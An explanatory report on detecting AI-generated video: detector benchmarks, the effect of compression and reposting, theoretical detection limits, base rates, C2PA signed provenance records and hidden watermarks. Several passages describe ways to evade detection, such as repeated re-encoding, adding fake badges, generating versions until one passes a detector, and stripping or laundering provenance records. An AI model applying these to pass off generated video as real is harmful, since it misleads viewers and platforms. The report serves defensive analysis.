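AIGVDBench normally trains detectors on videos from one generator, Open-Sora, and tests them on all the others. Many detectors reach an AUROC of 100% on Open-Sora itself. One of these, a video classifier called MViTv2, averages 66% across the 20 open generators, including its 100% on Open-Sora.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors on DF26, their collection of clips of people speaking. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos in which software swaps or re-animates faces. On a newer set of face manipulations, they scored between 75.6% and 94.3%. On DF26, the best detector, GenD-PE, scored 69.7%, and DFD-FCG fell from 94.3% to 49.8%.

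Some scores were far below 50%. A detector called Effort had an AUROC of 13.6% on clips from Grok Imagine, which means that, given a generated clip and a real one, it usually rated the real one as more likely to be generated. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 86.4%, so the scores did reflect a real difference between the two kinds of clip, but in the wrong direction. Nobody could have known to reverse them without labelled Grok clips. On text-to-video clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5, the same detector had an AUROC of 68.8% without reversal.

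To find out how much of the failure came from old training data, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from a single open model. They trained it only on official-statement scenes, of which DF26 has 71 real examples, and tested it on the other two kinds of scene.

| Training clips | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Mean, all generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
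| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from a first frame | 96.8% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 69.9% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2, from a first frame | 88.5% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 50.6% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3, from a first frame | 74.7% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 65.5% | 72.3% |

The HunyuanVideo result is encouraging because training on a small set of clips from this free model raised the detector's AUROC to at least 93.1% on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. But it did not improve detection of Kling 3.0, and training on clips from the other two open models helped much less. Wan 2.2 clips did not even help with Wan 2.6, another Alibaba model. A platform could hardly have predicted these results, so it would need labelled clips from each important generator to know whether its detector works.

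Detectors also miss more AI-generated videos when the generator is given real frames to work from. Liang and colleagues had Wan 2.2 generate videos from the same 1,830 crisis descriptions with text alone, with a real first frame, and with real first and last frames. Five set-ups of vision-language detectors flagged an average of 70.5% of the text-only videos, 42.7% of those with a real first frame, and 28.3% of those with real first and last frames. The same set-ups flagged about 26% of the real clips, so they could barely tell real clips from generated ones that had real first and last frames.

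Seven older detectors did not show this steady decline. Their average AUROC rose from 33.4%, which is worse than guessing, to 50.9% with a first frame, which is about the same as guessing, and then fell to 44.6%. When Liang and colleagues set the thresholds for 5% false alarms, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the clips, depending on the generator.

Sun and colleagues' detector, CaDet, does better on new models. They passed real clips through several video encoders and decoders, then trained part of CaDet to tell each original from its copy. The original and the copy show the same scene and go through the same later processing, so they differ only in the decoding. The researchers trained another part of CaDet on ordinary examples of real and generated video. With Open-Sora as the only generator in its training data, CaDet reached 78.5% on DF26, and 85.2% when they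 added the score for the four-frame cycle. The best of 15 earlier detectors retrained on the same Open-Sora and real clips reached 70.4%.

CaDet averaged 88.3% on three newer models, including Seedance 2.5. The real clips in that comparison came from DF26, so differences in subject matter may account for some of that score. The part of CaDet that learns from ordinary examples seems necessary, because a version trained only on real clips and their decoded copies scored above 90% on AIGVDBench but 51.3% on DF26's commercial generators.

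### Compression and reposting

A clip that reaches a platform may already have gone through WhatsApp, X and someone's screen recorder. Liu and colleagues measured how six platforms compress video and used this to simulate reposting. Before compression, the detector WaveRep had an AUROC of 93% on their clips. After five rounds of compression, it was near 50%, which is the level of random guessing. Another detector, D3, started at only about 69% and stayed there throughout.

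Several 2026 methods appear much sturdier. The detector in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) kept an average AUROC above 92% after H.264 compression at a rate factor of 28 (higher numbers mean stronger compression). *Latent Advection Deficit* reports a drop from 85.5% to 84.2% at its strongest setting. In *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 16% but was still 74.2% at a rate factor of 30.

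These results conflict less with the collapse of WaveRep than they seem to. A rate factor of 28 compresses video more heavily than the 23 or 24 that Liu and colleagues measured for X and WhatsApp, but it was applied only once, and reposting may also change the size or frame rate. The frame rate can matter more than the compression. In a small pilot with 32 pairs of clips, the full *Latent Advection Deficit* model fell to 59.8% at 10 frames a second, perhaps because objects move too far between frames for the software to follow them.

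Liang and colleagues re-encoded clips, halved their width and height, cut them to 8 frames a second and added a fake news badge. Together, these changes lowered the average hit rate of the five vision-language set-ups from 46.0% to 1.4%. Eight frames a second is unusually low, but milder changes also lowered the hit rate substantially. Re-encoding alone brought it to 29.9%, and re-encoding plus the badge brought it to 14.0%. The badge also made the detectors more likely to call real clips real, though a logo shouldn't count as evidence because anyone can add one.

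Compression also makes it harder to tell which parts of an edited video were generated. *VICA* (2026) describes a method for marking the generated region, which would help with a clip like the mayor's. After compression, the overlap between the marked region and the actual generated region fell by about 11 to 15 points, compared with 28 to 34 for a rival method.

Detectors also flag real footage as fake. Liu and colleagues tested real clips with autofocus that kept readjusting, coloured fringes, sensor noise and the slant that phone cameras give fast-moving objects. D3's false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on these than on ordinary real clips. Two leading vision-language detectors missed more fakes when the scene was a war, crime or disaster, or looked like security-camera footage. Liu and colleagues attribute these misses to the fakes' low quality, chaotic motion and plausible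 stories, which match genuine footage of such events. Software is therefore especially likely to misjudge a shaky phone video from a war zone, whether it is real or fake.

Unlike a newsroom that finds a clip online, a platform can run its detector on the uploaded file before compressing it. This helps when the clip comes straight from the generator, but it can't restore what another app has already removed.

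### NVIDIA's Synthetic Video Detector

The chip company NVIDIA sells a detector of this general kind. NVIDIA's *synthetic-video-detector* (2026) gives its release date as 16 April, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia AI helps newsrooms detect fake videos* describes its presentation to news organisations at the graphics conference Siggraph. The software looks for statistical and frequency traces, not implausible events. It crops each frame to 504 × 504 pixels, runs it through two general vision models and scores it from 0 to 1, then combines the scores into one probability for the video.

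NVIDIA trained its Synthetic Video Detector on real videos and 1,400 clips from each of four open text-to-video models. The detector classified 85.64% of an internal set of 4,000 videos correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new Synthetic Video Detector can identify fake AI videos* gives NVIDIA's results on AIGVDBench as 92% without compression, 87% at 15% compression and 82% at 50%. None of these figures shows separately how often the detector catches generated videos and how often it wrongly flags real ones. None of the four models used for training is among the popular commercial generators of late 2026.

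NVIDIA says the traces survive compression and carry over between generators. That claim calls for some caution, because NVIDIA's model card cites the research behind WaveRep, the detector that fell to near chance after five rounds of reposting. Liu and colleagues did not test NVIDIA's product, though, and it may well hold up better. The European Broadcasting Union tried the public demo and had mixed results (EBU, 2026).

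NVIDIA also says it deliberately made the detector more prone to false alarms than to misses. Whether that is a good choice depends on who uses the detector and how much of their video is AI-generated.

### A limit on every possible detector

Better engineering can fix a bad threshold or stale training data, but it can't overcome the limit on detection that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* Although the paper is about text, its theorem applies to any two distributions, including those of real and generated video.

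The starting point is again the total variation distance, TV. If a detector has a false alarm rate of *f*, its hit rate is at most *f* + TV, and of course never more than 1. AUROC is the average hit rate as *f* runs from 0 to 1. Averaging the upper limit gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the best possible detector could reach an AUROC of at most 0.68. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it could catch at most 21% of generated clips.

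The formula also works in reverse. A detector that achieves a certain AUROC proves that the distributions are at least some distance apart:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

This is useful for LTX 2.3. In the DF26 study, people could not tell its clips from real ones when it continued a real first frame. On the same kind of clip, the detector DFD-HR reached 83.8%, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.43 after allowing for some uncertainty from the small sample. The clips therefore still differed substantially from camera footage statistically, even though people could not see the difference.

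The real first frame made LTX clips harder for people to spot, but all nine detectors scored higher on clips with the frame than on clips made from text alone. The detectors were therefore measuring something other than what viewers were looking at.

Clips that fool people may also be harder for vision-language models to detect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 34.3% of the 633 crisis clips that fooled all five reviewers, but 49.9% of a comparable mix of clips from the same generators. The average AUROC of the seven older detectors barely differed between the two sets, although it was already near 50%, which is chance level.

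A poor result from today's detectors, by contrast, is weak evidence about the theoretical limit. GenD-PE scored 66.5% on Grok clips before retraining and 96.8% after, so the distance must have been at least about 0.75 all along.

Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that better generators will bring the two distributions closer together. They estimated that larger language models did produce text closer to human writing. The same trend seems likely for the features of video that viewers notice, because companies train their models to please viewers. Sun and colleagues argue that invisible traces are different, since developers have no reason to remove them. That is plausible for companies that don't mind detection. But a company could remove a trace by accident when it redesigns its decoder, and anyone with an open-weight model can try to remove one.

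### Do more clips, or longer ones, help?

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to one sample at a time. If a checker has several independent samples from the same source, small differences add up. Unless the two distributions are identical, enough samples will bring AUROC as close to 100% as anyone likes. The number needed grows roughly as

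*n* ∝ (1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − AUROC))

so halving the distance means collecting about four times as many samples. In one of their experiments with text, judging two passages from the same source instead of one raised a detector's AUROC from 73% to 97%.

A weak test might flag 60% of generated clips and 40% of real ones. On a single clip from an even mix, it would be right 60% of the time. Given independent clips that are either all generated or all real, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time with 25 clips and about 98% with 101. This could help a platform judge an account that posts only generated video, but it would help much less with an account that posts both generated and real video.

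A long video contains far fewer independent samples than frames. A 30-second shot at 24 frames a second has 720 frames, all with the same scene, lighting and generator settings. If a detector wrongly flags one frame because of the camera's noise, it will probably flag the next one too. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that dependence increases the number of samples required.

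A simple model gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose that a detector averages its frame scores, and that the errors in any two frames have a correlation of *ρ*. Then *n* frames are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 720 frames are worth about two. With *ρ* = 0.1, they are worth about ten. A longer single shot therefore adds little to this kind of average, though it may still give a detector more chances to find a physical mistake or a cycle in time. A video with many separately generated shots adds more.

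Splicing real footage between the generated shots would bring the video's average score closer to a real video's. A platform could respond by scoring each shot separately, but each shot adds another chance of a false alarm. If a real ten-minute video has 60 shots and the detector wrongly flags 2% of shots, independently of one another, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%.

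The uploader can use extra samples too. If a detector catches 80% of clips and its results on different attempts are independent, someone who generates five versions has a 67% chance that at least one gets through. Anyone with access to the detector can check each version before posting. Sadasivan and colleagues tried this with text, making ten paraphrases of each passage and keeping the one the detector scored as least likely to be AI-generated. With false alarms held at 1%, a strong detector's hit rate fell from 100% to 80%.

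### How often a flag is right

Suppose a platform receives a million uploads and has a detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%. These rates are generous by the standard of *Reality Perception Gap*.

| Share of uploads generated | Generated videos flagged | Real videos flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 18,000 | 82% |
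| 1% | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% |

The detector is the same in every row, so a flag always multiplies the odds that a video is generated by 80/2 = 40. When 10% of videos are generated, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 40:9. When 1% are generated, it raises them from 1:99 to 40:99, so a flagged video is still more likely to be real.

The last row would be much worse with WaveRep's measured rates of 14.1% for catching generated videos and 1% for wrongly flagging real ones. The platform would catch 1,410 of its 10,000 generated videos and wrongly flag 9,900 real ones, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

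If 1% of uploads are generated, a detector that catches 80% of them would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% for 90% of its flags to be right. Most of the test sets here are too small to measure a rate that low. DF26 has 271 real clips, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.37%. A platform would have to measure false alarms on tens of thousands of its own real videos, and measure them again as phones and editing apps change.

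If about half of the doubtful clips an editor checks before broadcast turn out to be generated, 98% of the assumed detector's flags are right. A false alarm leads only to a few phone calls to the person who filmed the clip, so NVIDIA's preference for false alarms over misses makes sense here. But a platform that labels videos automatically and has the same preference would put an AI label on a great many people's real footage.

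## Reading a signed record of origin: Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records that a tool attaches to a file it makes or edits. A platform can read what the tool did instead of inferring it from the pixels. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the open standard for these records. A record signed by a well-known generator is far better evidence than a detector's score. But records are easy to lose and some tools never write them, so a platform can infer almost nothing from a missing record.

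### How a tool builds a record

A record starts with *assertions*, which are statements about the file, such as which software made it, when, and what an edit changed. One assertion must contain a *hash* of the file, which is a number that software computes from the data. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 256 bits long however big the video is. Changing any part of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

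The tool then writes a *claim*, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it. Signing uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature with a private key and keeps that key secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to the claim, but can't produce a new signature. In symbols, if *F* is the file without its record, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the assertions and *k* is the private key, then

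*h* = SHA-256(*F*), which goes into one of the assertions

*C* = the list SHA-256(*a*₁), …, SHA-256(*a*ₙ)

*s* = Sign(*k*, *C*)

(The real claim also holds a few details, such as the software's name.) The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*. A file can contain several manifests, and the newest is the *active* one.

The hash has to leave out the record, because the record contains the hash. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the technical specification, handles this for MP4 video by listing the parts of the file to skip. The software also hashes the positions of the other main parts, so nobody can rearrange them unnoticed.

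The claim contains two lists of assertions. The signer is responsible for everything on the first list. The second list holds information from other sources, such as text that a user typed in, and the signature shows only that nobody has altered this information since it was signed.

### Whose signature counts

Anyone can make a pair of keys and sign a video as "World News". Certificates are meant to stop such signatures from fooling people. A certificate is a signed document in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular organisation or product. Web browsers use the same technology to check that a site is the one it appears to be.

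C2PA keeps its own list of accepted authorities, the C2PA Trust List, rather than using the browsers' lists. According to C2PA (2025), an authority can join if it follows C2PA's certificate policy. Under C2PA's Conformance Program, companies that make cameras, editing programs or generators sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their products follow the standard and protect their keys. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the program to the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices.

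Software that checks a record can give it three levels of approval. A manifest is *well-formed* if its contents follow the rules. It is *valid* if the signature also matches and the certificate was in date and not revoked. It is *trusted* if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the checker's list. The fake "World News" record could be valid, but a checker that used only the C2PA list would not report it as trusted.

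Checkers must include the C2PA list, but they may add other lists and let users add signers they know. Two checkers can therefore disagree about the same file even when both are working properly.

Certificates expire, so tools should also get a time-stamp from an independent service to prove that the signature existed on a certain date. Without a time-stamp, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires. A Sora clip with an intact, time-stamped record can still be checked even though OpenAI has closed Sora, because the checker needs only the file and its own lists.

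### How a record describes AI

The main sign of AI use is a field called the *source type*. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives four relevant values from a vocabulary kept by the news-standards body IPTC.

| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A trained model made all of it, without existing media as a main input | A clip generated from a text prompt |
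| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A generative model added to, corrected or enhanced the material | The mayor's interview with a new background |
| `compositeSynthetic` | A mix of elements, at least one of them generated | A news report that includes a generated scene |
| `humanEdits` | A person did this part | A cut or a colour correction |

Some videos don't clearly fit one value. When a model generates a clip from a real photograph, the first value seems wrong because existing media is a main input, but "enhanced" is an odd word for fifteen seconds of invented movement. The makers of two generators could reasonably choose different values for the same kind of clip.

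A platform also has to check which action the value belongs to. In one of C2PA's examples, an AI tool enhances an existing file, and that step has the value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. In another, an AI tool removes a tree from a picture, and the value is `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. If a platform applied the label "made by AI" to every file with `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` in its record, it would mislabel the enhanced file.

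The tool can add the model's name, the prompt, reference pictures and settings such as the random seed. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and tells developers to get the writer's consent before including them.

### A generated clip in a news report

Suppose a broadcaster wants to show how a plane crashed. A producer generates a 15-second reconstruction from a prompt, an editor cuts it to 9 seconds, and the newsroom puts it into a two-minute report with filmed interviews.

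For a fully generated clip, the generator writes a manifest with a `created` action, the time, its own name and the source type `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. A checker then shows a trusted signature from the company behind the generator, a statement that a model made the whole clip, and confirmation that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

When someone cuts the clip to 9 seconds, the editing program checks the original, copies the generator's manifest into the new file and adds its own manifest. The new manifest has an `opened` action that points to the original clip as the *parent*, then an `edited` action with the source type `humanEdits`. It also has a new hash, because the file's contents have changed. The checker now shows the editing program as the latest signer, with human edits on top of a clip made by a model. Software that displayed only the active manifest would show "human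 edits" for a video in which a model generated every pixel, so a platform has to read the earlier manifests too.

The checker can still verify the generator's signature, but it can't check the generator's hash without the 15-second file. It has to rely on the result that the editing program recorded when it opened the clip, so the reliability of a chain of manifests depends on the programs that wrote it. If someone had tampered with the clip before then, a program that worked correctly would have recorded the mismatch, but a faulty one, or one designed to deceive, might not have.

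To make the news report, the newsroom's software starts a new video and could give it the source type `compositeSynthetic`. It adds a `placed` action for each piece of footage and lists the pieces as *components*. The new file also includes both of the reconstruction's manifests. If the interviews came from a camera that doesn't write records, the checker lists their provenance as unknown.

The software can also mark where the generated material appears in the video. C2PA's example marks a face replacement between 32.5 and 47.0 seconds, inside a rectangle that covers part of the frame. This would let a platform label those seconds instead of the whole video, but the location is optional, and some editing tools can't supply it.

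An editor sometimes needs to remove something from an earlier manifest, such as a location that would identify a source. The standard allows this if the editor declares the removal in the new claim, but it prohibits removing the list of actions, where the generator recorded that a model made the clip.

### Changing one pixel

Suppose someone changes one pixel of the finished report with software that doesn't write records, and leaves the broadcaster's manifest in place. The signature still matches the claim, and the claim still matches the assertions. But the hash of the file no longer matches the one in the record, so the checker reports `assertion.bmffHash.mismatch`.

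The forger could replace the old hash with the new one, but then that assertion would no longer match its entry in the claim. If the forger corrects the claim too, the signature fails, and creating a valid one requires the broadcaster's private key. The forger could sign the altered video with another key, but the broadcaster would no longer be the signer.

Deleting the whole record is much easier. The checker then finds nothing, just as it would with most old holiday videos.

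A mismatch also doesn't show what changed or why. If an app re-encodes the report for a smaller screen and copies the old record into the new file, the checker gives the same error as it does for the forged pixel. To avoid this error, the app would have to write a new manifest that describes the conversion.

### Long videos and live streams

Hashing a complete film before playing it would be slow, so the standard lets tools divide a video into pieces and combine their hashes in a *Merkle tree*. With four pieces whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the top of the tree is

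*r* = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

To check the third piece, a player computes *h*₃ and needs only *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂) to work out *r*. With 1,024 pieces, it needs ten extra hashes. The record can also store a lower row of the tree, so that the player needs fewer. When a viewer jumps to the middle of the film, the player can check that part straight away.

This doesn't work for a live broadcast, because nobody can finish the tree until the programme ends. Version 2.3 of the specification, dated January 2026, added two methods for live video, and the Streaming Video Technology Alliance (SVTA) has published software that checks both. In the simpler method, every segment of the stream carries a full manifest that identifies the segment before it (SVTA's *Manifest Box Validation*). In the other, the stream opens with one full manifest and a set of temporary keys, and each later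 segment carries only a small signature made with one of those keys (SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation*).

The small signatures add much less data to a stream than full manifests do. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports that the signatures added 0.56%, compared with about 5% for full manifests in earlier work on streams below 1.5 megabits a second.

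Both methods have to protect the order of the segments as well as their contents. Otherwise, someone could take two genuine, signed segments of a speech and leave out the one between them.

### What a valid record proves

If a record is trusted and the hash matches, a platform knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The C2PA list is for hardware and software, so the signature will often identify a product, such as an editing program, rather than the person who used it.

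C2PA itself says that the record does not prove its statements are true. The word "trusted" is a little misleading here because it refers only to the signer's certificate. A dishonest signer could mark a fully generated video as `humanEdits`, and the signature would still pass verification. An authority can revoke the certificate afterwards, but only after someone notices the false label. The Conformance Program tests products, not the videos people make with them.

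A signed record can also mislead people when every statement in it is true. Someone could generate a clip, delete its record, open it in a well-known editing program and make it slightly brighter. The program would write a new record, signed by a respected company, that shows a file of unknown provenance and a human edit. A platform that took any trusted signature as a sign of human work would accept the clip.

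Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show whether a video misleads its viewers, as the mayor's interview would with a flooded street behind her.

### How records go missing

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads and downloads, format conversion, resizing, screenshots and deliberate removal as ways a record can be lost. C2PA also acknowledges that platforms that don't support the standard routinely remove or damage records. Neither gives a figure for how often this happens.

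Platforms usually re-encode uploads, which can remove the record, and older software often discards extra data it doesn't recognise. No improvement to the signature could stop a screen recording from losing the record, because the recorder captures the picture on the display and saves it as a new file without ever handling the original.

Many videos never had a record. The standard is voluntary, and someone who runs an open-weight model can skip the step that writes the record. Even a company that supports the standard may leave records out of some of its files.

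When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it stated that all Sora videos embedded C2PA metadata. One user downloaded videos from the Sora 2 website and checked them with C2PA's command-line tool and the official Verify page. The videos with a visible Sora watermark, the only kind available without the $200-a-month Pro plan, had no C2PA metadata. A video that a Pro user downloaded without the watermark did have it.

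This was one person's test, and OpenAI may have changed the downloads later. But a single Sora video without a record contradicts a statement about all of them, and the gap affected every user below the most expensive plan. Someone could also crop out the visible watermark, which would remove a large part of the picture but leave the video with neither signal. The tester didn't consider this a serious danger, because free websites can remove C2PA records anyway.

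For these reasons, a checker that finds no record should not conclude that a person filmed the video. OpenAI follows this rule in its public checking tool, which gives no definite answer if it finds neither a record nor a watermark. The tool launched for images in May 2026 and added audio in July.

### Recovering a lost record

A company can keep a copy of each record in an online database, which C2PA calls a manifest repository. If a video later loses its record, a checker can look for the copy using either a hidden watermark that contains the record's identifier or a *fingerprint*, a summary of how the video looks or sounds that stays roughly the same after re-encoding. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (version 2.2 of the specification) gives the example of a four-minute video with one fingerprint for its first 133 seconds and another for the rest, so a search might still succeed with only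 part of the video.

Either way, somebody must have stored the record in a database before it went missing, the database must still be online, and the checker must know which database to search. C2PA keeps a public list of watermark and fingerprint methods that can include the addresses of lookup services, but in September 2025 its members were still discussing how to find a service without a central directory.

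Fingerprint searches can also produce false alarms. If a database holds 10 million videos and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search would return about ten wrong videos on average. C2PA recommends that a person review records found by fingerprint.

A record recovered through a watermark contains the hash of the original file, which won't match a re-encoded copy. The watermark match therefore shows that the two videos are related, but not that they are the same. For example, someone could alter the speaker's mouth and voice in a real interview that a broadcaster had signed and watermarked. If the watermark survives, a search will return the broadcaster's genuine record for the fake interview. The standard forbids tools from using a watermark or fingerprint in place of the exact hash, but a platform could still design a label that treats a watermark match as an exact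 match. A safer label would present the recovered record as the history of a similar video and let people compare the two videos.

Searching can also reveal what someone is checking. A journalist who uploads a leaked video to a lookup service gives its operator a copy. C2PA's design lets the checking software read the watermark on the journalist's own computer and send only the identifier, but the operator still learns which record the journalist requested.

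### The case for the standard, and the objections

C2PA presents Content Credentials as a complement to fact-checking, media literacy and detectors, not as a cure for misinformation. It argues that without them, publishers and artists have no secure, standard way to attach a file's history and carry it from one program to the next. In February 2026, C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard.

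Some critics object to the certificate authorities. A filmmaker who writes their own software may produce valid signatures that aren't trusted until an approved authority issues a certificate. C2PA replies that such certificates have worked for more than 30 years, including in web browsers and signed PDFs, and that any organisation can apply to its programme.

The live-streaming service Streamplace has built a version without certificate authorities. It attaches a manifest to each one-second segment and signs it with the streamer's own public identifier. This is a good way to show that the same account signed two videos, but it is less useful for telling whether a video came from a generator, because anyone can create an identifier, and it doesn't show what software made the video. A platform would also need a list connecting keys to known generators, which is roughly what C2PA's list provides.

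Another concern is whether the standard gets enough outside scrutiny, since one coalition writes and administers it. As of September 2025, C2PA had not requested any independent review of its specifications. It pointed instead to two public reviews, one by the US standards agency NIST and one by the National Security Agency with partner agencies in allied countries.

A more serious weakness is that the standard is voluntary, which limits what a platform can gain from it. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 uploads are generated. Suppose that half of those 200 came from tools that write records, and that one in five of those records survives until upload. The platform would find 20 generated videos, with hardly any false alarms. Of the remaining 9,980 videos, 180 would be generated, so their share would fall only from 2% to 1.8%. If nine in ten records survived instead, the platform would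 find 90 generated videos but still miss the 100 made with tools that don't write records.

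## Reading a hidden watermark

A hidden watermark is a faint change to the picture or sound that people don't notice but matching software can read. Because it is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot or re-encoding that would strip out a signed record. It holds much less information than a signed record, often under a hundred bits, which is enough to identify the company behind the generator but not to list the edits made to the video.

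A watermark also avoids the limit on detectors, because a company that marks its output deliberately makes generated video differ from real video. Software designed to read the mark can therefore raise far fewer false alarms than the detectors in the previous tests. But it only finds marks that a generator added and that are still intact.

### Two ways to hide a message

The usual method adds the mark to a finished video. Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024), in *Video Seal*, describe a version that Meta has released for anyone to use. It has two networks, an embedder that adds the mark and a reader that recovers it. The embedder takes a frame *x*, shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels, and a message of 96 bits, and produces a faint pattern *w*. The software enlarges the pattern to the size of the original frame and adds it:

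*x*(marked) = *x* + *α* · *w*

A larger *α* makes the mark easier to read but also easier to see. To save time, the software computes a new pattern only for every fourth frame and copies it to the next three.

The researchers trained the two networks together. The embedder marks a frame, the training software damages it at random, such as by cropping, rotating, brightening or compressing it, and the reader tries to recover the message from what is left. The software then adjusts both networks so that the reader gets more bits right and the marked frame stays closer to the original. A third network tries to tell marked frames from unmarked ones, which pushes the embedder towards patterns that are harder to notice. In the last stage, the researchers freeze the embedder and train only the reader, so it improves without further change to the video.

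The watermark changes the video only slightly. *VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four video watermarks, and its quality figures imply that one of them, Video Seal, altered colour values by about 3 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

The other method puts the message in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Each number in that noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so the software can choose the signs to encode a scrambled message and leave the sizes random. To anyone without the key, the result looks like ordinary noise, and the model turns it into an ordinary clip. To read the message, detection software runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, then checks the signs. VideoShield, one of the four watermarks in *VideoMarkBench*, hides 448 bits this way.

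Running a generator backwards is slow. VideoShield's reader took about 11 seconds per video, while the slowest of the other three readers took 46 milliseconds. At those speeds, checking a million uploads on one machine would take VideoShield's reader about four months and the other reader 13 hours. *SIGMark* (2026) identifies the same problem in recent marks of this type, along with weak resistance to edits that change a video's timing, and proposes a method to fix both.

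*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google chose to add its SynthID mark after generation so that the same embedder would work with any generator, although the embedder has to be fast and must not spoil the picture. The paper describes a three-way trade-off between picture quality, the mark's resistance to damage and the length of the hidden message. A mark also adds detail that the video format has to store. As a result, Meta's first production version needed about 20% more bandwidth for the same picture quality, according to the company's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025). Engineers reduced this increase by marking only selected frames. Some marks were visible despite high automatic quality scores, so Meta had people inspect the videos.

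### How many bits have to match

Reading a watermark is a statistical test. Compression usually damages a few bits, so the detector can't require a perfect match, but it also can't allow too many errors, because an unmarked clip will match some of the bits by chance.

Suppose that a company picks a random message of *n* bits. The reader returns *n* bits for any video, marked or not. If the video is unmarked, each of those bits has an even chance of matching the message, so the chance that at least *k* of them match is

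P(*k* or more) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) / 2^*n*, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

With a message of 8 bits and a threshold of 7, this is (8 + 1) / 256, or 3.5%, which is far too high for a platform. Longer messages do much better:

| Message length | Matches required | Share of bits | Chance that an unmarked clip passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 27 | 84% | 1 in 17,700 |
| 96 bits | 67 | 70% | 1 in 15,100 |
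| 96 bits | 72 | 75% | 1 in 2.1 million |

The first two rows show the thresholds that Jiang and colleagues used to keep false alarms below 0.01%. The 96-bit mark can lose 29 bits and still pass, but the 32-bit mark can lose only 5. Raising the threshold for the longer mark from 67 to 72 bits makes false alarms more than 100 times rarer.

Pooling frames helps the reader recover a damaged message. Video Seal's reader averages its estimates of each bit over many frames before setting it to 0 or 1. If compression leaves each bit in each frame with a 60% chance of being right, a single frame reaches 67 matches about 3% of the time. Taking a majority vote on each bit over five frames with independent errors raises that to about 42%, and with 25 frames the reader almost always reaches 67. The false alarm rate stays the same, because the reader still compares one string of 96 bits with the message.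 In practice, neighbouring frames tend to be damaged in the same way, so the reader would need more than 25 to do as well.

Jiang and colleagues compared seven ways of pooling and found that combining the frames' estimates of each bit before scoring usually worked better than scoring each frame and averaging the scores. Another rule accepts a video as marked if enough of its frames pass separately. It missed the fewest marked videos after ordinary edits, but it was the easiest to fool with a forged mark because only a few frames have to pass.

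In the earlier example of a million uploads, 1% of them generated, only 29% of the videos flagged by the assumed detector were generated. Suppose half of the 10,000 generated videos carry a 96-bit mark, and four in five of those marks survive until upload. With a threshold of 67 matching bits, the watermark reader finds 4,000 generated videos and misses the other 6,000. It also wrongly flags about 65 real videos, so 98% of the videos it flags are generated.

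The formula is exact if the company picks a new random message each time, but a company may put the same message in millions of clips. If the reader tends to return similar bits for many unmarked videos, a message that happens to resemble those bits could match a lot of them. The company therefore also has to measure false alarms on real footage. Jiang and colleagues found none in 1,000 real clips, but this shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

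Longer messages can also identify the account that made a clip, but this requires a stricter match. If a reader compares a clip with a million possible 96-bit messages, one per account, it has a million chances of a false match. To keep the overall false alarm rate below 0.01%, it would need 79 matching bits instead of 67.

### What the public readers accept

The tools that companies often call detectors are watermark readers, and each looks for particular companies' marks. Google's SynthID Detector has the widest coverage. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) announced that Google had opened the tool's website to everyone on 7 October 2026, after more than a year of testing with journalists and researchers.

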